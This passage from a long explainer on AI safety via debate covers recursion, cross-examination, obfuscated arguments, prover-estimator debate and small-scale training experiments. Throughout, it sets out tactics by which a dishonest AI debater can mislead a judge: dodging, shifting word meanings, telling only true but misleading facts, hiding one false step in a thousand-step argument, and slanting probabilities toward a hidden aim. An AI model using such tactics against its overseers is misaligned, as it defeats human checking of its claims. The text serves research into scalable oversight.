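5. The debate stops at a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if no challenged objections remain. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

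Dodging an objection is much less useful under these rules, because the next round may focus entirely on that objection. The dishonest debater can still try to control which objection the next round covers. If a randomly picked debater chooses, the dishonest one can return to the same question every time they are picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score each time the debater chose which part of the argument to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can choose several times, expose it, and recover the lost points by winning. A dishonest debater can also choose, but if the honest argument contains no mistake, they will never find one that lets them recover the points.

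The same charge might help with a tactic that researchers have since seen in AI systems trained to debate. The critic saves its best objection for the last turn so that nobody can answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, proposes forbidding new arguments in the closing speeches, a rule from American policy debate, which is a competitive format for students. A reply to the post suggests instead letting a debater pay for an extra round to respond.

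Once the dispute is about a single narrow claim, dishonest debaters can also win by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano solved this by scoring the debaters on how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. If the claim is true, it favours the dishonest debater by only 1.02 to 1 (0.9999 divided by 0.98). If it is false, it favours the honest debater by 200 to 1 (0.02 divided by 0.0001). On a logarithmic scale, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so exaggerating loses on average.

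### Saying only true things

A dishonest debater doesn't have to say anything false. Suppose they are arguing that the water level falls when the ice cube with the air bubble melts. They could make three claims:

1. Part of the bubble is below the waterline, where it takes up space.
2. When the ice melts, the air escapes.
3. Air that has escaped no longer takes up space in the water.

All three can be true, and together they seem to show that the water level must fall, but they leave out the water that the melting ice adds. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space that the whole cube, bubble included, took up below the waterline.

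Recursion makes this tactic harder to answer because the honest debater has to object to one of the three claims, and none of them is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to debate that question and explain what the three claims leave out. The judge then has to think about how several facts fit together, which is harder than checking one of them, but the debate is about the actual mistake.

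The team noticed something similar on a larger scale. Dishonest debaters often began by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this framework than when they put forward their own explanation. This is one reason the rules have both debaters write an argument at the same time and then criticise each other's, so that neither gets to define the problem first.

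People also mislead one another with true statements outside debates. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models slant accurate facts towards a goal, draws on earlier findings that the choice of facts, the order of arguments and even the precision of numbers can affect what people conclude. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), researchers split accurate evidence into short posts and arranged them so that models reading the feed drew a conclusion the evidence did not support. These studies show that the tactic is powerful, but not that it would survive the extra question, because none of them included an opponent who could object to the overall impression.

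### Words that change meaning

Recursion divides an argument into small pieces. This gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead, by using a word in one sense in one piece and in another sense in the next.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They say that three of them are no greater than 5, and two are between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second claim is false because only 7 is left. The debater hides the error by including 5 when someone challenges the second claim and excluding it when someone challenges the addition.

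Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and then retreats to a weaker one under attack. In general, the dishonest debater argues that X is true and implies Y, so Y is true. X has one meaning that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false.

The team first ran into the problem in a debate about what happens when air escapes from a large bubble inside an iceberg floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

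The displacement of a floating object is the amount of water it pushes aside. To see what is wrong with the argument, suppose that the tub is full to the brim, the ice weighs 900 grams, and the hole holds 300 cubic centimetres of air below the waterline. The iceberg must push aside 900 grams of water to float, which is 900 cubic centimetres. At first, 300 of these are air and the other 600 are ice. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are below the waterline.

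| Meaning of "its displacement" | Before the air escapes | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 600 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and air together | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |

The total doesn't change, so no water spills. But if the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater says they meant the displacement of the ice, which has gone up by 300 cubic centimetres. If the honest debater accepts that increase but disputes that water spills, the dishonest debater says they meant the displacement of the whole iceberg, and an increase in that would make a full tub overflow.

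The honest debater can tell the judge that the word meant one thing in the first round and something else in the third. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked but was not reliable. The explanation has to fit into 250 characters, and the judge is concentrating on the last round. The judge also can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters don't have room to define every term. "The displacement due to the iceberg" has several reasonable meanings besides these two, including the air that the iceberg pushes aside. These are fairly familiar ideas, so the team expected the problem to be much worse in subjects less familiar to the judge.

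### Cross-examination

The honest debater could expose the trick by finding out what the dishonest debater meant before the dishonest debater knew which part of the argument would be attacked. Cross-examination makes this possible when the debaters are AI systems. A copy of the debater is saved when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later in the debate.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. There are three possibilities:

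- The copy usually says that it means only the ice. The honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the next step, pointing out that the ice takes up more space but the air no longer takes up any.
- The copy usually says that it means the ice and the air. The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, because the air doesn't sink. It escapes.
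- The copy refuses to answer or rejects both meanings. The honest debater rephrases the question, and if that fails, shows the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

The copy can't pick the convenient meaning because it doesn't know which one that will be. It could answer at random, but the rules let the honest debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answers to show the judge. If the copy tosses a coin each time, all ten answers have only a 0.2% chance of agreeing. Otherwise, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory answers.

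The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. A debater can also use the questioning to establish early which claims the opponent accepts, or to make the opponent take a position on a subject they have avoided.

Barnes told Filan that her first idea was to make debaters write down in advance every claim they might use. This was hopeless, because an opponent can take an argument in too many directions. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested questioning a version of the debater that hadn't seen the later part of the debate. The debater then has to behave as if it had written out its whole argument in advance, without having to do so.

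Language models are easy to cross-examine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers can run several copies of the same model, or remove the earlier messages of the debate from what the model sees. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this as erasing the opponent's memory and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. In policy debate, by contrast, the speaker being cross-examined has heard everything so far and can adjust their answers to it.

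### Why copies raise the limit from PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets debate settle more problems in theory. Without it, perfect debate can settle only problems in PSPACE, because everything that matters has to fit into a transcript the judge can read. A computer could work out who should win by trying every possible debate, using only enough memory for about one transcript at a time.

With cross-examination, the debaters can argue about something far too long to write down. Barnes and Christiano showed that this raises the limit to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. NEXP is like NP, except that solutions can be exponentially long and can take exponentially many steps to check.

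For example, suppose there is a network of 2^200 people, and a short program can tell us whether any two of them know each other. Alice claims that everyone can be given a red, green or blue hat so that no two acquaintances have the same colour. She can't write out the full list of hats. In an ordinary debate, Bob could name two acquaintances and ask for their colours. Alice would know which pair he was asking about, so she could say that the first has a red hat and the second a green one. She could do this for any pair, even if no way of giving out the hats works for the whole network.

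Bob can now ask one copy of Alice about the first person and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows about the other question, so they can only answer safely by following the same list. If Alice's claim is false, every possible list gives some pair of acquaintances the same colour, and Bob asks about that pair. If the copies don't follow a list, he can ask several of them about the same person and show that their answers differ. In either case, the judge only has to compare two colours. If Alice's claim is true, her copies can follow a list that works, and Bob won't find a contradiction.

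As with PSPACE, this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, since Bob has to find one bad pair in an enormous network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore studied a setting where an honest debater needs only polynomial time. Their judge checks a single step when cross-examination is allowed. Otherwise, the judge has to read complete snapshots of the computer's memory, so the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the task uses.

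They also use it to stop Alice from picking the chance outcomes that suit her. Whenever the process under debate requires a random number, Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the copies answer independently and at least one of the numbers is truly random, the result is also random and neither debater can control it.

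This also lets a debate handle questions people disagree on. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks it has a clear flaw. She has to state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, several people judge the study, and Alice wins if about 75% of them see the flaw. The guarantee is useful only if small errors in these percentages don't add up to a large change in the final answer.

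### Cross-examining people

Experimenters can't save a copy of a person, but Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes.

With backtracking, the debaters tell each other in advance as much as they can about what they mean. If one of them then gives a surprising answer to a question about an earlier statement, the debate goes back to the round where that statement appeared. The debater commits to the new answer, and the opponent can make different choices from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could prolong the debate forever by giving more surprising answers.

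The other method uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners debate. If the honest debater suspects that the opponent has changed the meaning of a word, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate up to the point where the word appeared, and answers the same question. The honest debater's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is right, the honest team wins.

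Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a reader commenting on *Writeup* pointed out that a blind guess is right half of the time, so any debater who expects to lose should issue a challenge. Under the simpler rules that Barnes and Christiano later describe, the absent partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the question, with no guessing. This gives debaters a good reason to leave their partners clear notes about what they meant.

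Both methods are imperfect imitations. Two honest teammates can disagree about a difficult question. According to another comment, a dishonest debater could exploit this by asking about something so obscure that honest partners would probably answer differently. Copies of a model are more alike, but they can also make mistakes. If an honest copy gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, an opponent who asked ten times would have almost a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to quote.

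### What cross-examination leaves open

Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest strategy might still beat cross-examination, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency. A debater can always say that a question is badly framed. The team hoped the honest debater could quote this reply to stop the dishonest debater from relying on the same claim later. But some questions really are badly framed, and an honest debater has to be able to say so without looking evasive.

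Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but the opponent, which is a copy of the same model, can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret. Anything that lets a player predict their teammate also lets the other team predict them both. The team thought that this game has no equilibrium, which would be a problem because the case for debate rests on what debaters do at equilibrium. Being predictable does little harm to an honest debater, but that doesn't guarantee that training will settle on honesty.

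The judge's instructions may also cause problems. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so catching one lie would decide the debate. This is simpler than weighing two whole arguments. But early in training, both debaters may say many false things, and a judge who follows this rule may not reliably reward the one who says fewer.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a debate design without recursion, in which a judge trained on questions with known answers evaluates a single continuous conversation. Its designers expected it to be less brittle, but accepted that settling some questions would take a lot of resources or be impossible. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, told AI debaters to stick to one general position throughout. They worried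 about a different kind of ambiguity, in which a model trained to be truthful avoids defending its false answer by rewording it until both debaters are saying much the same thing.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that cross-examination punishes debaters for being inconsistent from one claim to another, whereas a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, does not. Without this penalty, a debater can define a term differently in each claim, which is the same freedom the debater had in the iceberg debate.

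Even if cross-examination worked perfectly, debaters could still choose which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study debaters who want to win but also have a second aim that the judge isn't checking. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for instance, a debater might always pick examples that make one building firm look bad. The judge could reach the right verdict about the bridge and still form a distorted opinion of the firm. Holland and colleagues show that, in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol with cross-examination, a debater can slant every reported probability slightly without losing. Each round reveals little about the hidden subject, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest having the opponent look for a persistent slant over many rounds, which limits this strategy but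 gives the judge more work.

All of these remedies depend on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong, so they don't work against obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct such arguments.

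## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument?

In one of OpenAI's physics debates, Beth Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far two pipes squirt water. She was confident that, ignoring friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued that pressure is lower where water flows faster (Bernoulli's principle), so the pressure differs between the pipes and one squirts farther. Barnes and colleagues report that she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw.

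The judge might have sided with the perpetual-motion argument anyway, but the team wanted one small claim to decide each debate. If the honest debater doesn't know which claim is false, the debate may never reach it.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could often deliberately make arguments whose flaws neither side could find. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* claims that a debate reaches roughly the same verdict as examining the whole argument would, and it still calls obfuscated arguments the primary way this claim could fail.

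### Two debates that look the same to the judge

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion against Bob with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Now suppose Alice's conclusion is true, all 1,000 steps are correct, and Bob is the dishonest one. He can say exactly the same thing.

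| | Alice's conclusion is false | Alice's conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | It is false | It is true |
| What Alice tells the judge | A mistake is unlikely, so trust the argument | A mistake is unlikely, so trust the argument |
| What Bob tells the judge | There is a mistake, but I can't find it | There is a mistake, but I can't find it |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

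A judge who checks 50 of the 1,000 steps at random has a 95% chance of missing the mistake. So the judge needs a policy for arguments in which nobody can find a flaw. If the judge accepts them, Alice can win with false conclusions. If the judge rejects them, Bob can defeat any long argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake.

The honest debater could try to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why this may not work. The claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from long experience, which is hard to pass on to a judge during a debate.

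### How to hide one false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how to build an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. The statement "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

Alice wants to argue for F, which is false. She picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

Together, the two claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. If Bob doesn't know whether A is true, he can only guess which claim to dispute.

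Alice then splits each claim in a similar way. To defend any statement X, she picks a new statement Y and claims both Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both claims are true, because any implication that concludes X is true when X is true. If X is false, exactly one claim is false, which is the first if Y is true and the second if Y is false.

Suppose Alice uses B to split the first claim and C to split the second. She now has four parts, and the false one depends on facts neither debater knows.

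| Is A true? | Is the other statement true? | The only false part |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob has a one in four chance of finding the false part. Each further level doubles the number of parts but still leaves exactly one false, so his chance falls to one in 1,024 after ten levels and about one in a million after twenty. Cross-examination doesn't help him, because a copy of Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either.

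A string of nested implications would not persuade a judge, but Barnes and Christiano describe a version of the recipe for ordinary language. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that she can easily defend a false claim.

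The prime-counting game has a similar weakness if Bob can't work out the true counts. In a counting example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate for longer ones. Suppose both know the total for one long range, and Alice overstates it by eight. She estimates the count for each half and raises both estimates a little so that they add up to her false total. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half to dispute, so he picks one at random. Alice's argument contains roughly eight errors, and each random choice leaves about half of the remaining errors behind. After 20 halvings, Bob's chance of reaching an error is about 1 in 131,000.

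### Knowing that a number has factors without knowing the factors

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and in 2020 nobody knew a practical way to find them. But a quick calculation called the Miller-Rabin test can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. So both debaters can be confident that RSA-2048 has factors, even though neither can name one.

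Bob, who is honest this time, reports the result of such a test and proves that the test works. His proof has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. She chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely. If Bob could reliably tell which claim to dispute, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor. But he can't, so he can say only that at least one of her claims is wrong, and Alice can say the same about the two parts of his proof.

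Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor means very little. A judge could learn to distrust arguments like Alice's. One reader also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of Bob's proof.

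The example shows that two debaters can know a flaw exists without being able to find it, but to fool a judge, Alice would need an argument that looks more like an honest one. Barnes and Christiano point out that this is plausible, since people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### How strong is the evidence from physics?

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of subquestions with the dishonest answers filled in. They saw no easy way to find the mistake without looking at every item, because nothing in the early branches showed which half contained it.

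They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison, and these looked uncomfortably similar. Each already had around 30 items with less than half of the argument expanded. For the honest side to win at the bottom of the tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask. In another honest tree, about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had reached one item, because that part needed rebuilding. So a judge can't assume that the side with the tidier argument is right.

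But this is thin evidence for a general claim about experts. The people who found the arguments hard to refute had also written them, and the questions all came from a single area of physics puzzles. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". A physicist new to the arguments might have found some of the flaws in minutes. On the other hand, people may not be naturally good at this kind of argument, so AI systems could be better at it.

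An expert who finds an argument suspicious may still lose the debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that Alice's setup will make the problem needlessly messy. That feeling may be reliable, but the judge can't check it. Barnes and Christiano therefore count an obfuscated argument as successful if it looks normal to the judge, even if an expert finds it suspicious.

The free-form debates are weaker evidence. Barnes and Christiano found examples of the tactic there too, but dishonest debaters could also evade questions and exploit ambiguous words, so it is unclear how much the obfuscation helped them.

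### Why limited debaters can't reach PSPACE

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can run only polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA.

MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, is essentially the complexity class NP with a little randomness in the checking. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it with a polynomial-time program that can use random numbers. If the answer is yes, some proof makes Arthur accept with probability above two-thirds, and if the answer is no, every proof has less than a one-third chance of fooling him.

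Debate falls back to MA because Bob can be sure of finding a lone hidden flaw only by checking the whole argument. The argument therefore has to be short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full. If they can do that, they don't need a clever way of choosing branches. Barnes and Christiano note that both debaters could write out their complete proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read them.

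Robust arguments are an exception. Suppose an argument has 1,000 parts, but its conclusion fails only if at least 100 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding a mistake. The newer protocols described below depend on arguments being robust in this way.

Many important questions may lie outside these limits. Human experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. An engineer may rightly distrust a bridge design because it resembles several that failed, even if she can't derive the problem from principles a layperson accepts. Barnes and Christiano expected AI systems to have a lot of this kind of knowledge, learned from patterns in data, and suspected that debate would not help much in checking it.

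### When every step is plausible but the outcome is not

A long argument can also mislead the judge even if Bob can't dispute any single step. For example, if the argument claims that a coin landed heads a thousand times in a row, each flip is plausible but the whole sequence is not. Irving and colleagues considered how Bob might respond.

Suppose the question is whether a flood wall will hold for the next 1,000 days, and everyone agrees that each day has an independent 30% chance of rain. In Alice's simulation, it rains on 400 of the days, and the town floods. The expected number of rainy days is 300, and the chance of 400 or more is less than one in a billion.

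Repeatedly halving the simulation only leads the judge to a single rainy day, which is plausible on its own. Irving and colleagues suggest that Bob could sometimes win by choosing a measurement that reveals the pattern, such as the total number of wet days. He could also present a different simulation in which every day is just as plausible but the wall holds. This would show that Alice's simulation doesn't settle the question, though it wouldn't prove that Bob's weather is typical. They left the general problem open.

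In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, both debaters help choose the random numbers, so Alice can no longer pick the weather. The protocol also prevents obfuscated arguments, but it has a considerable drawback.

### Making Alice write out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires Alice to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to a mistake, and the judge examines only that step. It is called doubly-efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

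Under these rules, Alice can't use her argument about RSA-2048. To show that the number has no factors, she would have to write out a separate check for each of more than 10^300 candidates. A shorter argument would skip steps, and Bob would notice.

The protocol relies on three assumptions:

- A complete argument exists that is short enough for the debaters to write and that a person could, with enough patience, have checked.
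- The debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step.
- If people disagree about individual steps, small errors in estimating their views don't change the final answer much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number K to measure how sensitive the final answer is to changes in the human answers. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. K is small when the question is what share of a population would say yes, because one person's answer hardly affects the result. K is very large when the question is whether an odd number of people would say yes, because changing one answer reverses the result.

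The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. The constants are also large. When K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human ratings of the one disputed step. This kind of proof doesn't require small constants, but "a constant number of judgements" is not yet a practical number to collect.

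The protocol therefore saves the judge time, but it stays within the MA limit and does not extend the range of arguments that limited debaters can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this limitation with an AI programmer, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether another protocol could handle arguments too long to write down while still giving the honest debater an efficient way to win.

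### Letting Bob be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate, which three of the same researchers helped to develop in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to identify where Bob's estimates are wrong, which she cannot do if neither debater can locate the flaw.

The game goes like this:

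1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into parts. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true, given the truth of each part.
4. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false parts.
5. A random draw from these probabilities marks each part true or false, and the rule turns the result into a verdict on the claim. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.
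6. Alice picks one part, and the next round is about that part and Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob first says that a claim is 90% likely, and Alice says this is too high. If his probabilities for the parts imply only 60%, Alice gains 0.3 on average, before weighting. If they imply 95%, she loses 0.05. So Alice gains from an inconsistency in Bob's probabilities only if she correctly predicts its direction.

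Later rounds count for more. If each round counts four times as much as the previous one, a debate with three levels of splitting has weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and then 1 for the human judgement. A small reward at the start, with a weight of 1/256, is given if a draw from Bob's first probability matches Alice's answer. If Bob lies, he must eventually contradict himself or face the human judge. The growing weights ensure that an honest Alice then gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

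Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each part is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance, which is correct. Alice picks a part and says that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and once in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and saying "too high" doesn't help her either.

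*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose errors gain her almost nothing and who needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every outcome equally likely, corrects him wherever Alice could detect a bias, and shows that he needs only a limited number of corrections. But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, so training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

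The computation required also rises steeply with the number of parts, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

### Why some honest arguments still lose

Bob's new freedom creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct proof with 1,000 steps. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step. Alice can point this out, but she gains very little by doing so. A judge who can't find a flaw by checking is no better able than before to tell this proof from an obfuscated argument, and the protocol rejects both.

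An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every part being right. The paper calls this stability and measures it with a number ρ. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

For a proof that needs all 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. Suppose instead that Alice argues that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If exactly 10 are wrong, and each of the 40 is equally likely to be among them, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

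Training on debates d levels deep takes about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. A dishonest Alice can use any argument, because Bob's guarantee doesn't require stability. An honest Alice loses, even though she is right, unless she can find at least one stable argument and correctly answer every subquestion it could lead to.

The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and co-authored the corrected version from July 2026.

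In October 2026, Li and colleagues presented a protocol that drops most of the estimating. Bob can either pick one part of Alice's argument at random for the next round or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he objects and is right, Alice loses. In their example, Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick catches an error about a quarter of the time. But if she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, one error could reverse the majority, and Bob can win by objecting.

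The new protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate in two ways. Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers on average over many questions, with a Bob who has adapted to Alice's strategy. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. With three levels of splitting like the first example, each debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie, even though the full argument has 970,299 pieces at the lowest level.

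Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If the judge can only ask people questions and can't inspect how they reach their answers, no protocol can reliably find the flaw with substantially fewer than ρ^d questions. In the logical construction with ten levels of two claims each, ρ is 2, so this is again about 1,024 questions. The new protocols can stop Alice from benefiting from a flaw that nobody can find, but checking a tightly linked argument still takes many questions.

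This may be tolerable in mathematics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and saving debate for conclusions that rest on plenty of imperfect evidence. The difficult cases are long chains of informal reasoning in which every step matters and no computer can check them.

### A test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended a proposed answer by breaking it into subclaims, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue. Two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority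 vote.

The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. In each of up to 100 training rounds, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. Every fifth round, reinforcement learning updated the prover to earn more reward.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities remained erratic. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, even though the 8-billion-parameter model trained for four days.

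A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model helps explain why. The prover's first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator put its probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou are right to say that their results don't refute the theory. The theorem applies to arguments whose parts determine the truth of the whole, and it requires an estimator that responds well to the prover. The training failed to meet these conditions, because the prover couldn't reliably produce such an argument and the estimator was barely better than guessing.

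Guan and Hou's experiment can't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not an artefact of scale or of how they implemented the protocol. The prover had at most about 20 rounds of updates in the main run, so it isn't surprising that it changed so little. They themselves list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. They also changed the game by training the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts about subclaims, whereas in the original protocol its payoff is the opposite of the prover's. Anyone using debate on tasks beyond human judgement wouldn't have reliable verdicts for every subclaim.

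Still, the experiment points to a real gap in the theory, which proves that a good estimator exists but not that ordinary training will find one.

Guan and Hou also didn't construct any arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced them, so their experiment provides no evidence about obfuscated arguments. They recommend first checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then training the estimator alone on well-formed subclaims, and only later training both models together and testing them on hidden flaws. Researchers have now proposed a trial with human players. People can already break down a claim and estimate probabilities, so this trial could test hidden flaws before anyone solves the training problem.

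## Does training AI systems to win debates make them honest or only persuasive?

The theorems about debate assume perfect play, but training rewards whichever arguments win. If a confident falsehood sways the judge more often than a correct explanation, training will make confident falsehoods more common.

Irving and colleagues admitted in 2018 that training a very capable AI system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but argued that the problem isn't unique to debate. Any system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, can learn to fool the source of the reward. They hoped an opponent would make this harder, but they saw several ways training could go wrong.

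### The worries of 2018

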